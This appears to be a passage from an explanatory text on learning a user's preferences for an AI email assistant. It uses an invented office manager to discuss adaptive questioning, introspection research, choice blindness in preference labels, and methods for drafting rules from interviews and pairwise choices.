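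A person's preferences are less definite than an animal, and choosing questions this way brings smaller gains. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people like an AI system to explain things. Their system, CAPE, first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, someone who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences.

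On a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8%, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%. But giving everyone an answer suited to the average user, without asking any questions, scored between 72% and 82% depending on the subject, only four to six points below CAPE. Choosing questions well rather than at random saved about one question in six. Most of CAPE's advantage evidently comes from what it knows about other people. An interviewer without such knowledge about office managers would have to learn more from Dana herself.

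*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extended OPEN toward rule writing. GUIDE can ask about a person's rules as well as their choices, score free-text remarks against its features, and add a feature partway through the conversation. It stores hard rules separately from the weights, because no weight on privacy, however large, means the same as "never". The researchers tested it on five types of simulated investor choosing among 75 portfolios. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio was than the best one for that investor. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.28 and OPEN's was 0.68. After five questions, GUIDE's was 0.04, more than 90% below OPEN's.

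That comparison is uneven because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and data from a real survey of investors, while OPEN used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and features the model invented. Compared with recent language models that asked their own questions, GUIDE reached its best recommendation sooner for two of the five investors and roughly matched them for the others. Its recommendations also became less stable with more than five questions, and for two investors a version limited to comparisons ended up better.

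Developers could instead train a language model to choose informative questions, which would avoid the calculation during each interview. Evidence is mixed on whether this skill carries over to new tasks. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that it does, while *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trained a model to imitate a Bayesian questioner, found no comparable transfer between its tasks.

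### When the true wish is not on the list

Suppose Dana, a hypothetical user, actually wants to check any message that mentions a price or a colleague's health, whoever receives it. When asked whether an internal message may go out unchecked, she says "no" because she is thinking of sick notes. When asked about a client message, she says "yes" because she is thinking of confirming a meeting. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.68 to "ask before every message", 0.27 to "never ask" and 0.05 to "ask only before messages to outsiders". All three rules are wrong, but the system couldn't tell that from these probabilities.

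Following the scores wouldn't reveal the problem to the interviewer either. A question about whether the content of a message matters has an expected information gain of zero, because all three hypotheses predict the same answer. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves a version of this for scientific experiments. If every theory under consideration leaves out the same factor, a method that always picks the most informative experiment may never run the one that would expose the omission, even as its confidence grows. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method can also get stuck asking near-identical questions, because it measures only uncertainty within the model, not uncertainty about the model itself.

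A simple safeguard is to add a fourth hypothesis, "something else", with a probability of 10%, and to assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely if it is true. After Dana's "no" and "yes", its probability would rise to 30%. The 10% is arbitrary, but the increase is a signal to stop calculating and ask an open question. GUIDE has a more elaborate safeguard, which searches in the background for features that the person's remarks suggest but the model lacks.

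*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) does not use an explicit list of hypotheses. Instead, a language model simulates the person's future answers, and the system chooses questions that would make those answers less uncertain. This helps when nobody can write down sensible hypotheses, but a model that never simulates the right kind of answer would have the same problem as a list that omits the right hypothesis.

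### Questions that are hard to answer

Expected information gain is already low for confusing questions, provided the interviewer knows which ones are confusing. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a guess-the-celebrity game. It is hard to predict whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would be almost as hard if the player knew who the celebrity was, so asking gains about 0.01 bits. Asking whether the celebrity is European gains 0.80 bits. A simpler method that looks only for unpredictable answers would rate the two questions about equally, and in the researchers' test on film tastes it did no better than an ordinary prompt.

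In Dana's case, the order of the questions depends on a 10% error rate that nobody measured. The word "internal" might confuse her, since her office shares a mailbox with two contractors. If she answered the question about internal messages wrongly more than about 16% of the time, the client question would be the better one to ask. At a 30% error rate, the question about internal messages would gain only 0.12 bits.

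In MAPLE's route-planning tests, simulated users could answer about 64% of randomly chosen questions but only 43% of those the system ranked highest. The researchers conclude that the ranking favours difficult questions, probably because of how it measures uncertainty. MAPLE averages how uncertain the choice is under each set of weights, rather than calculating expected information gain. A pair of routes that are equally good under every set therefore scores highest, although the answer would reveal almost nothing about which set is right.

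Mahmud and colleagues added a filter that used a language model to read the user's earlier comments about difficulty and skip questions the user probably couldn't answer. This raised the share of questions users could answer to 58%. In the household task, where about 20% of the top-ranked questions were answerable, the filter produced only two or three more usable answers over 30 questions. The simulated users were programmed to give up when two options were too close on what mattered most to them. Real people may find other questions hard, including ones with long examples or unfamiliar words.

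### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The calculation for Dana treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally likely, but a cautious person may say "no" whenever she is unsure. If Dana wrongly said "no" 30% of the time and wrongly said "yes" 10% of the time, her "no" about internal messages would raise the probability of "ask before every message" to only 0.75, not 0.90. An interviewer relying on the original calculation would be too confident and would probably stop too soon.

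A wrong model of her mistakes harms both the interviewer's choice of question and the interpretation of her answer. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) notes that the updated probabilities can then be biased, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that the question scores also become unreliable. The method in the 2026 paper prepares for the worst case within a set distance of the assumed model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual update with one that is less sensitive to a wrong model. It reports results about as good as the standard method's when the model is right, and usually better when it is wrong. For a short interview, it is simpler to repeat the calculation with two or three different error rates and see whether the chosen question changes.

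### Compared with a free interview

People don't seem to find questions chosen by calculation harder to answer. Handa and colleagues' participants reported similar mental effort whether they answered OPEN's comparisons or GPT-4's open questions. But someone has to prepare the hypotheses or check the features a language model proposes, and for one person's inbox that work could take longer than the interview.

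Neither calculated questions nor free interviews are clearly more accurate. Calculation helps most when there are many well-defined possibilities and only a few questions can be asked. A free interview can uncover a wish that nobody had listed, but it may still reveal little about what the person would decide in a particular case. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), based on interviews with 46 people and their decisions in 25 moral dilemmas, concludes that interviews reveal traits but not decision policies. The strongest recent results for calculated questions come from simulated users, which don't get bored or change their minds.

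The calculation is easier to audit than a free interview, because a transcript doesn't show which remark led the model to a given prediction. With explicit probabilities, Dana could see that a single "no" raised one hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.90, and she could object to the 10% error rate behind that change. GUIDE logs every answer and turns each rule it finds in survey data into an English sentence that a developer can edit or reject before it affects anyone. But probabilities don't include reasons or exceptions, so whoever drafts Dana's rules will still need her own words.

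For a task as small as Dana's, it makes sense to find the hypotheses by free interview and save the calculation for a few permissions where a mistake would be serious. Dana said "no" about internal messages and "yes" about client messages, so the next question should be open: what would a message have to contain for her to want to see it first?

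## When the answers do not match what the person wants

The interviewer asks Dana, the invented office manager, that question. "A price," she says, "or anything about somebody's health. Clients shouldn't hear about that at all." A few minutes later it shows her two replies to a client who is waiting for her colleague Tom to join a call. The replies are identical except that one begins "Tom is off sick today" and the other "Tom can't make it today". Dana picks the one that says Tom is sick.

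A person's stated preference is what they say they want, and their revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. Neither is safe to rely on alone. If a drafter trusted only Dana's words, the rules would forbid the reply she chose. If the drafter trusted only her choices, the rules would let the assistant tell clients who is ill. People can also be wrong about why they chose something, or have no preference until asked. They will even defend choices they never made, and an interviewer can influence their answers.

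### Real choices, wrong reasons

If the interviewer asks Dana why she picked a draft, she will probably have an answer ready. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people cannot directly observe the mental process behind a choice, so they name a cause that seems plausible. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no.

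People also credit things that had no effect on them. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory of what moves readers.

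Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. More recent evidence suggests that this happens often. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of 300 people each. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which differed on nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded people who had used a single attribute, which made their task easy.

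Outside observers who saw all of a person's choices judged the weights less accurately than the person did. People therefore seem to have some inside knowledge and are not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had taken a shortcut and looked at only one.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. The shoppers had no real difference to report, and few people would think of position as a cause, whereas Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of attributes that did differ. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study is about the causes of a decision process, and that people may still be aware of the process itself. That may defend introspection in general, but someone drafting rules needs to know the cause. A rule based on the wrong cause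 will give wrong results when the real cause and the supposed one would lead to different choices.

Dana can therefore probably say how much she cares about speed and tone, if the interviewer names both. Her explanation of a single choice is less reliable. She said the formal apology sounded like a parking fine, but she may have picked the other one because it was shorter, or because of its position on the screen. The interviewer should shuffle the order of the drafts and repeat an important pair later with the order reversed. It can also test the reason she gave by offering a long personal apology and a short formal one. If she picks the formal one, length mattered more than she realised.

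### Preferences that form during the question

Sometimes a person has no preference to report until somebody asks. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people can rank the same options differently when asked in equivalent ways. Theories of rational choice rule this out because they assume procedure invariance, meaning that the method of asking should not affect the ranking.

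The standard demonstration uses gambles. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic call such results preference reversals in *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as Slovic's paper. The book includes their original experiment and an extended replication in Las Vegas.

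Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different orderings. Simon (2008) cites other researchers who say preferences are built, as in architecture, rather than uncovered, as in archaeology, and notes that people also change their preferences while they are deciding. If that is right, better questions cannot always recover an earlier preference, because there may not have been one. Armstrong's worry about underdefined values therefore applies even to ordinary interviews, and probably matters most for things the person has rarely thought about. Dana knew at once what should happen when a client mentions a lawyer, but she may never have considered how friendly to be with a client's new assistant.

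Suppose the interviewer asks Dana how long a client should wait for a first reply, and she says, "An hour." It then shows her a stiff reply sent after one hour and a friendly one sent after three, and she picks the friendly one. The first question made her think only about time. It would lead to a rule requiring a reply within an hour, which nobody would write after seeing only her choice.

The interviewer should ask about anything important in two forms, such as a number and a choice. If the answers disagree, it should show Dana both and let her decide which one the assistant should follow. The record should keep the disagreement, because the next person to ask may get a different answer. If there is time for only one form, the interviewer should use the one most like the decision the assistant will face, which for email is usually a choice between drafts.

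### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

Wu repeated the trick with the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which got its astronomy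 wrong, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% probably understates how many people noticed. Wu counted only explicit objections, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers were also unfamiliar text that participants had little reason to care about. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so they may have had little preference between the answers in many pairs. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Dana would probably object if the interviewer claimed she wanted automatic replies to lawyers, but she might well defend a greeting she hadn't chosen.

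A language model can accidentally misreport one of Dana's choices in a summary, or software can attach her answer to the wrong draft. If the interviewer then asks, "Why do you prefer formal greetings?", she may explain a preference she never had. Her explanation would then look like independent evidence that the mistaken record is correct. The exchange might also change what she wants. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices favored the faces they had been falsely told they chose, and others in which swapped answers to political questions shifted voting intentions.

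Checking a reward model's accuracy may not reveal such errors. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on a large public dataset after swapping some of its labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Errors in close comparisons, where people are probably least likely to notice a swap, did much more damage than errors in easy ones.

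The software should save both drafts and Dana's choice as soon as she makes it, without relying on the model's summary. The interviewer should ask for her reasons while both drafts are on the screen. To check a choice later, the interviewer should show her the pair again without telling her what she picked the first time.

Letting a second model answer for Dana would not avoid the problem. Wu tested fifteen models as judges, and nine of them almost always objected when told calmly that they had picked the other answer. But under mild pressure, when the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

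### Influence from the interviewer

An interviewer can also change a person's answers through its examples, wording or guesses. Li and colleagues checked for this in the GATE experiment. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after an interview with the share who did so after writing a prompt. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

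This test could detect a large shift in one direction across most of the group, but not whether any individual had changed, because nobody judged the test cases before the interview. If the interviews made five people stricter about stealing bread and five more lenient, the share saying "yes" could stay the same. The groups were also small, with about 25 people writing prompts and 75 being interviewed, so a gap on a single question would have to exceed roughly 23 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Combining many questions helps detect only shifts that appear across them. The comparison group had also just written a paragraph about its own preferences, and writing it may have changed those preferences too.

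Experiments on persuasion give more reason for concern. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports that language models were persuasive in both written paragraphs and Telegram conversations. People also became more confident in most conditions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the positions a model expressed influenced the political attitudes of participants, who did not know which model they were talking to or which way it leaned. Both studies tested whether a model could change people's minds. An interviewer that only asks questions gives people less to agree with, so its influence may be much smaller.

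People's impressions of an interviewer are weak evidence of whether it influenced their answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality, but people who had been influenced without noticing might give the same rating. Text and voice interviews also produced different styles of answer, so the choice between them can affect the record even if the questions are identical.

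Several easy precautions can reduce the risk of swaying Dana. The interviewer should ask for her view before offering its own guess, and if it gives an example on one side, it should give one on the other. It can also have her judge ten real emails before the interview and the same ten a week afterwards. Any changed judgements would show which entries to ask about again, though they would not prove that the interviewer swayed her, since she may just have thought harder. People's standards can also change while they grade an assistant's work, which is a separate problem for testing.

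### Which portrait is correct?

Some researchers infer what people want from ordinary conversation instead of interviewing them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a friendly bot whose instructions did not mention values. Participants also completed a standard 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey on their behalf.

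The researchers charted each participant's survey answers and the answers inferred from their chats, then asked participants which chart represented their values better, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) preferred the chart of their own survey answers, and five preferred the inferred one. With so few participants, the share in a larger group of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

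Neither figure shows which chart was correct. Participants judged the survey chart using the same picture of themselves that had produced it. Someone who exaggerates how much he cares about nature will do so in the survey, then recognise himself in the exaggerated chart. The choices of the five who preferred the other chart don't prove that the model described them more accurately than they could describe themselves. One had misread some of the survey questions, and another attributed her cautious answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale. They might also have liked a chart that was more flattering or more striking. To find out which chart was more accurate, researchers would need evidence independent of both, such as decisions the participants made later. Yun and colleagues make a similar distinction between perceived and actual alignment.

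The two charts partly agreed. The model gave the same score as the participant on 30% of questions and came within one point, on a six-point scale, on 64%. Some of its mistakes came from treating silence as evidence. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read the model's reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It is also why Dana's record needs a "not asked" entry. Without one, her silence about a topic could be turned into a score, and a fluent explanation could then persuade her that the score was right.

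### Asking about the contradiction

One GATE participant wrote in a prompt that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues suggest that people may not understand their own preferences clearly or completely, especially on technical subjects. But the participant might just have forgotten that universities use other endings, or clicked the wrong button. The participant was not interviewed and nobody asked about the contradiction, so it remains unexplained.

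Dana's interviewer can show her what she said and the reply she picked, without calling either one a mistake, and ask, "If this client writes again tomorrow, which reply should the assistant send? What would have to be different for you to want the other one?" Her answer should distinguish between four readings of the mismatch.

| Reading | What Dana might say (invented) | What to do with the record |
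|---|---|---|
| A slip | "The other one. I didn't notice it said 'sick'." | Keep the stated wish and discard the choice. |
| An unstated exception | "This one, because Tom told the client himself." | Keep the stated wish and add the exception. |
| A changed mind | "This one, for anybody. Being off sick is harmless." | Replace the stated wish, and ask again another day. |
| A wish she does not endorse | "The other one. I was annoyed with Tom and wanted the client to know it was his fault." | Keep the stated wish, and do not learn from the choice. |

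A slip and a wish Dana does not endorse lead to the same written rule, but they affect preference learning differently. Slips are roughly random, so more choices will tend to outweigh them. If Dana is often annoyed with Tom, however, she may make the same choice every time, and a reward model would learn that choice as her preference. Similarly, one of Yun and colleagues' participants felt that a wish to be rich had unintentionally come through in his chats about doing a PhD. An assistant could not tell from the chats whether he wanted it to act on that wish.

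Dana says that Tom had told the client himself on Monday. That is a plausible reason, which by Nisbett and Wilson's account is exactly the kind people supply whether or not it is true. The interviewer therefore waits until they have discussed other things, then shows her the same two replies about another colleague, Ruth, who has told no clients that she is ill. If Dana still picks "off sick", her reason was wrong or incomplete. In this example she picks "can't make it", so the exception goes into the record:

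| Situation | Wish | Strength | Exceptions | Her own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply to a client would mention a colleague's health | Leave the health information out | Not asked | The colleague has already told that client | "Clients shouldn't hear about that at all." |

Dana's own words now contradict the exception, and the interviewer should leave them unchanged and add her later explanation beside them. One comparison, about a colleague with an ordinary illness, supports the exception. Dana has not said whether the assistant may repeat a diagnosis that a colleague shared with a client, or how it would know what the colleague had told the client.

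## Drafting rules from conversations and from choices

The record for Dana, the invented office manager, now holds her answers and several choices between replies, but none of it is yet a rule the assistant can follow. From "Just something that says we've seen it", it's unclear which messages need such a reply, and a choice between two drafts doesn't include a reason. A rule based on either has to go somewhat beyond the evidence. Drafters tend to make different mistakes when they work from a conversation than when they work from choices.

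### From a conversation to a numbered list

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* describes CLIPR, a method for requests that several actions would satisfy. If someone asks for a drink with their sandwich, iced tea, water and coffee are all correct answers, and only knowledge of the person shows which one they would like. CLIPR works as follows:

1. The developer collects about ten example tasks, each with several acceptable actions. The model never sees which action the person prefers.
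2. The model looks for preference dimensions, which are attributes that differ between the options, such as temperature or sweetness. It sets aside any dimension that an earlier answer has settled.
3. It asks the person about one of the remaining dimensions, adds the answer to the transcript, and returns to step 2.
4. It stops when it judges that it knows enough, or when it reaches its limit on messages.
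5. It writes a numbered list of rules from the transcript and the example tasks.

The example tasks determine which topics the model's questions cover. In the interview procedure for Dana, a person had to choose the areas to ask about, whereas CLIPR could find them by comparing possible replies to ten of her old emails. But if none of those emails mentions a lawyer, the comparison gives CLIPR no basis for questions about lawyers.

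The last step can add things the person didn't say. The instructions to write "complete, actionable, and specific" rules encourage a model to fill gaps. In the paper's example, someone on a diet says they like sweet things and prefer healthy snacks. One of the resulting rules is to pick the least sweet option when only indulgent snacks are available. The example omits eleven turns of the conversation, so the person may have asked for this rule, but it fits badly with what they say in the part shown.

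The same illustration also shows a model misapplying an accurate rule. The rule forbids caffeine after lunch, but at three in the afternoon the model chooses iced tea over coffee and cola. It describes the tea as "non-caffeinated style", although iced tea normally contains caffeine. Reading the rules back to the person might expose the doubtful snack rule, but it would not expose this mistake because the caffeine rule itself is correct.

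### Revising the list

Ten answers rarely cover everything, so an adaptive version of CLIPR revises the list while the assistant works. It handles tasks in batches and records its accuracy on each one, using the person's feedback or known answers. After the first batch, it always looks for a problem. Later it looks only when

$$\mu_{\mathcal H}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal B}>\alpha\,\sigma_{\mathcal H}$$

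Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal B}$ is the accuracy on the latest batch, and $\mu_{\mathcal H}$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal H}$ are the mean and standard deviation over all batches so far. The researchers set α to 1.5 in their main tests. In an invented example, five batches score 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% and 50%. The mean is 78% and the standard deviation is about 15 points, so the threshold is about 22 points below the mean. The last batch is 28 points below the mean, so the model investigates.

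It first decides whether the failures are worth examining. If so, it asks the person a question about them and rewrites the list if it decides the answer justifies a change. The software tests both lists on cases the assistant has already handled, and accepts the new list only if it is at least as accurate as the old.

This check on past cases makes the method hard to mislead. When someone deliberately gave misleading answers, the software accepted only 2 of 60 proposed revisions across three sets of tasks, and its accuracy was 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher than when it accepted every revision. The adaptive version also partly recovered when it started with rules that reversed all the person's preferences.

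But the test for problems compares the assistant only with its past, so an assistant that got half of every batch wrong would never trigger it after the first batch. With α at 1.5, even a total collapse in the second or third batch would not trigger it, because one bad result among so few makes the standard deviation too large. The check on past cases passes any revision that makes no difference to them, so a rule that is too broad can get through if the cases it would spoil haven't come up yet. The check would also require Dana to say what she wanted done with each past message.

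### How well the conversation worked

The researchers tested both versions on three sets of tasks. AmbiK contains ambiguous instructions to a kitchen robot. In Housekeep, the task is to decide where misplaced household objects belong, and in Mobile Manipulation, a robot must fetch things such as a soda. They compared CLIPR with GATE, which leaves the person's answers as a transcript, and with two methods that do not interview anyone beforehand. TidyBot summarises examples with known answers into rules, and CIPHER infers preferences from corrections to its mistakes. The results are averages over five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

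| Method | What the model works from | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive CLIPR | Rules from an interview, with later revisions | 84.6% | 42.5% | 67.1% |
| CLIPR | Rules from an interview | 82.6% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| GATE | Transcript of a 15-turn interview | 62.3% | 31.4% | 58.8% |
| CIPHER (better version) | Corrections to its mistakes | 71.7% | 42.1% | 58.4% |
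| TidyBot | Rules from examples with answers | 78.6% | 35.8% | 31.6% |
| Examples with answers | The examples themselves | 82.4% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| No information | The request alone | 50.2% | 26.9% | 33.8% |

An interview was not always better than examples. In AmbiK, about ten examples with answers did as well as CLIPR's rules, but in Mobile Manipulation, such examples did worse than no information. The preferences in Mobile Manipulation are strict rankings, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. A person can state such a ranking in one sentence, but a handful of examples leaves it mostly undetermined.

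The gap between CLIPR and GATE suggests that turning answers into rules helps a model use them, but the two methods also asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The gap disappeared on 55 further kitchen tasks with simulated users, where GATE was right on about 96% and CLIPR on 94% to 96%.

The tests also suited a method that produces rules. AmbiK's original annotators had conflicting preferences, so the researchers replaced them with an invented person defined by 57 rules. Mobile Manipulation likewise used fixed rankings. Dana's preferences probably fit rules less neatly, and the paper lists complex conditional preferences as future work.

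Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on the 55 kitchen tasks. Before the tasks, Adaptive CLIPR and GATE asked up to five open questions. On the 14 tasks similar to the examples, Adaptive CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. Adaptive CLIPR's lead over GATE, about two tasks per person, was statistically significant. But Adaptive CLIPR could also ask questions during the tasks, which GATE could not.

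On the 41 less familiar tasks, the three methods scored 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not significant. These tasks were evidently easier, since in the simulated version a model given no information about the user got 78% of them right, compared with 53% of the familiar ones. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the rules carry over to new situations.

The paper reports that 93.8% of participants agreed that the rules represented their true preferences. Zheng and colleagues found that people overlook faults after answering questions, which is a reason not to rely on that figure.

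### From choices to principles

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to produce choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this. Their method, ICAI, starts with choices between pairs of texts and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

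Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices model *M* makes when it follows the list *c*. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The limit of *n* principles prevents the method from writing a separate rule for every pair.

For each pair, a model sees which text the person chose and proposes several principles that might explain the choice. From Dana's two apologies, it might propose choosing the more personal one, the shorter one, or the one that uses "I". Software then groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one of the texts or marking the principle as not relevant. The software discards principles that don't help reproduce the choices and, by default, those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and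 keeps the top *n*.

This ranking favors principles that apply often. A principle with 40 correct votes and 28 incorrect ones is right only 59% of the time, but it scores 12, the same as one with 12 correct votes and no incorrect ones. The 10% threshold is a bigger problem for Dana. If lawyers come up in 2 of every 100 messages, ICAI would discard her rule about lawyers, even though she considers it absolute. Rules for rare but serious cases have to come from what a person says.

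Findeis and colleagues first checked whether the method could recover principles they already knew. They built datasets of 30 pairs, using three principles for each dataset. One dataset used preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The lists of principles the method produced often came close to the originals. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the choices better with these lists than without them, except where the principles matched what the model already preferred.

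They then used human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset of paired AI answers, with 65 pairs for drafting and another 65 for testing. Where people's preferences resembled the model's own, the principles made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. A harder test reversed every choice, so the principles had to make the model favour answers it would normally reject. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without the principles to 66% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Drafting from 324 pairs instead of 65 did not help, as GPT-4o's agreement was 61%.

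A result of 66% also means that about a third of the choices came out wrong. Findeis and colleagues describe such a list as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, meaning it loses information and different lists could fit equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) report a similar average of 64.5% from later tests across three datasets and several models. They add that many ICAI principles are too narrow or too vague, a problem they address with a refined version called ICAI+.

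### Better explanations and fewer duplicates

Several later methods keep ICAI's general idea but change how the rules are drafted or selected. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, a pair of texts and the person's choice, and prompts it to explain why the chosen text is better. The model then extracts rules from that reasoning and merges the rules from all the pairs into a list 1% to 2% as long.

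Wang and Xiong used 256 pairs and added the share of rules a reply satisfies to the reward for training another model. The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 after a correction for length, while the best alternative without the rules won 16.8%. The rules may not account for all of this gain, because a reply counted as satisfying a rule only if it was also concise. The model that checked the rules was also somewhat inconsistent. When it judged the same reply against the same rule 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average.

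DeepSeek-R1 is shown a choice that somebody else made and then explains it, so its reasons are guesses about that person's motives. These guesses can be plausible but wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson found with people's explanations of their own choices.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, test whether each explanation of a choice would lead a model to make the same choice, and remove those that would not. Their method, Auto-Rubric, drafts criteria for one pair of texts and asks a model to pick the better text using only those criteria. If the model picks the wrong one, the method revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

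Auto-Rubric then removes duplicates by selecting criteria that differ in meaning. It represents each criterion as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how varied a set of them is with a quantity called the coding rate:

$$C=\tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}\,E^{\top}E\Big)$$

The columns of *E* are the embeddings, |*R*| is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

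The process settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings. On RewardBench2, a test of how well a model picks the better answer, the criteria raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, but Qwen3-8B achieved most of the 80.9% without the criteria. Another trained reward model in their comparison had a higher average score than any model using criteria.

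Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% over four tests with Auto-Rubric and 84.5% with ICAI. Qwen3-32B gained more from Auto-Rubric, averaging 86.3% compared with 83.5% with ICAI. Selecting varied criteria scored 3.2 percentage points higher than selecting criteria at random on RewardBench2 and 1.3 points higher on another test.

Varied criteria are not necessarily accurate. A criterion that explains one odd choice will probably look different from the others, so a method that selects for variety is more likely to keep it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) selects criteria for judging images by how well they predict choices. It gives each criterion a weight, removes those whose weight falls to zero, and drafts new ones from the pairs that the list still gets wrong.

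### What a set of choices can reveal

All these methods rely on a language model to guess why someone made a choice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for ways the two texts in each pair tend to differ, without using the choices. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair using a few features from a limited set. Their networks had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model then examines pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers use people's choices to estimate how much each feature affects the chance that a text is chosen, after allowing for length.

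Movva and colleagues call the differences between the texts "measurable preferences" and the differences that predict people's choices "expressed preferences." If both texts in every pair are equally formal, no number of choices can show whether people like formality. Likewise, Dana's choices can't show which greeting she likes unless some of the drafts have different greetings.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, 60% of the explanations people wrote for their choices agreed with at least one active feature, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues warn that the features correlate with choices but may not have caused them.

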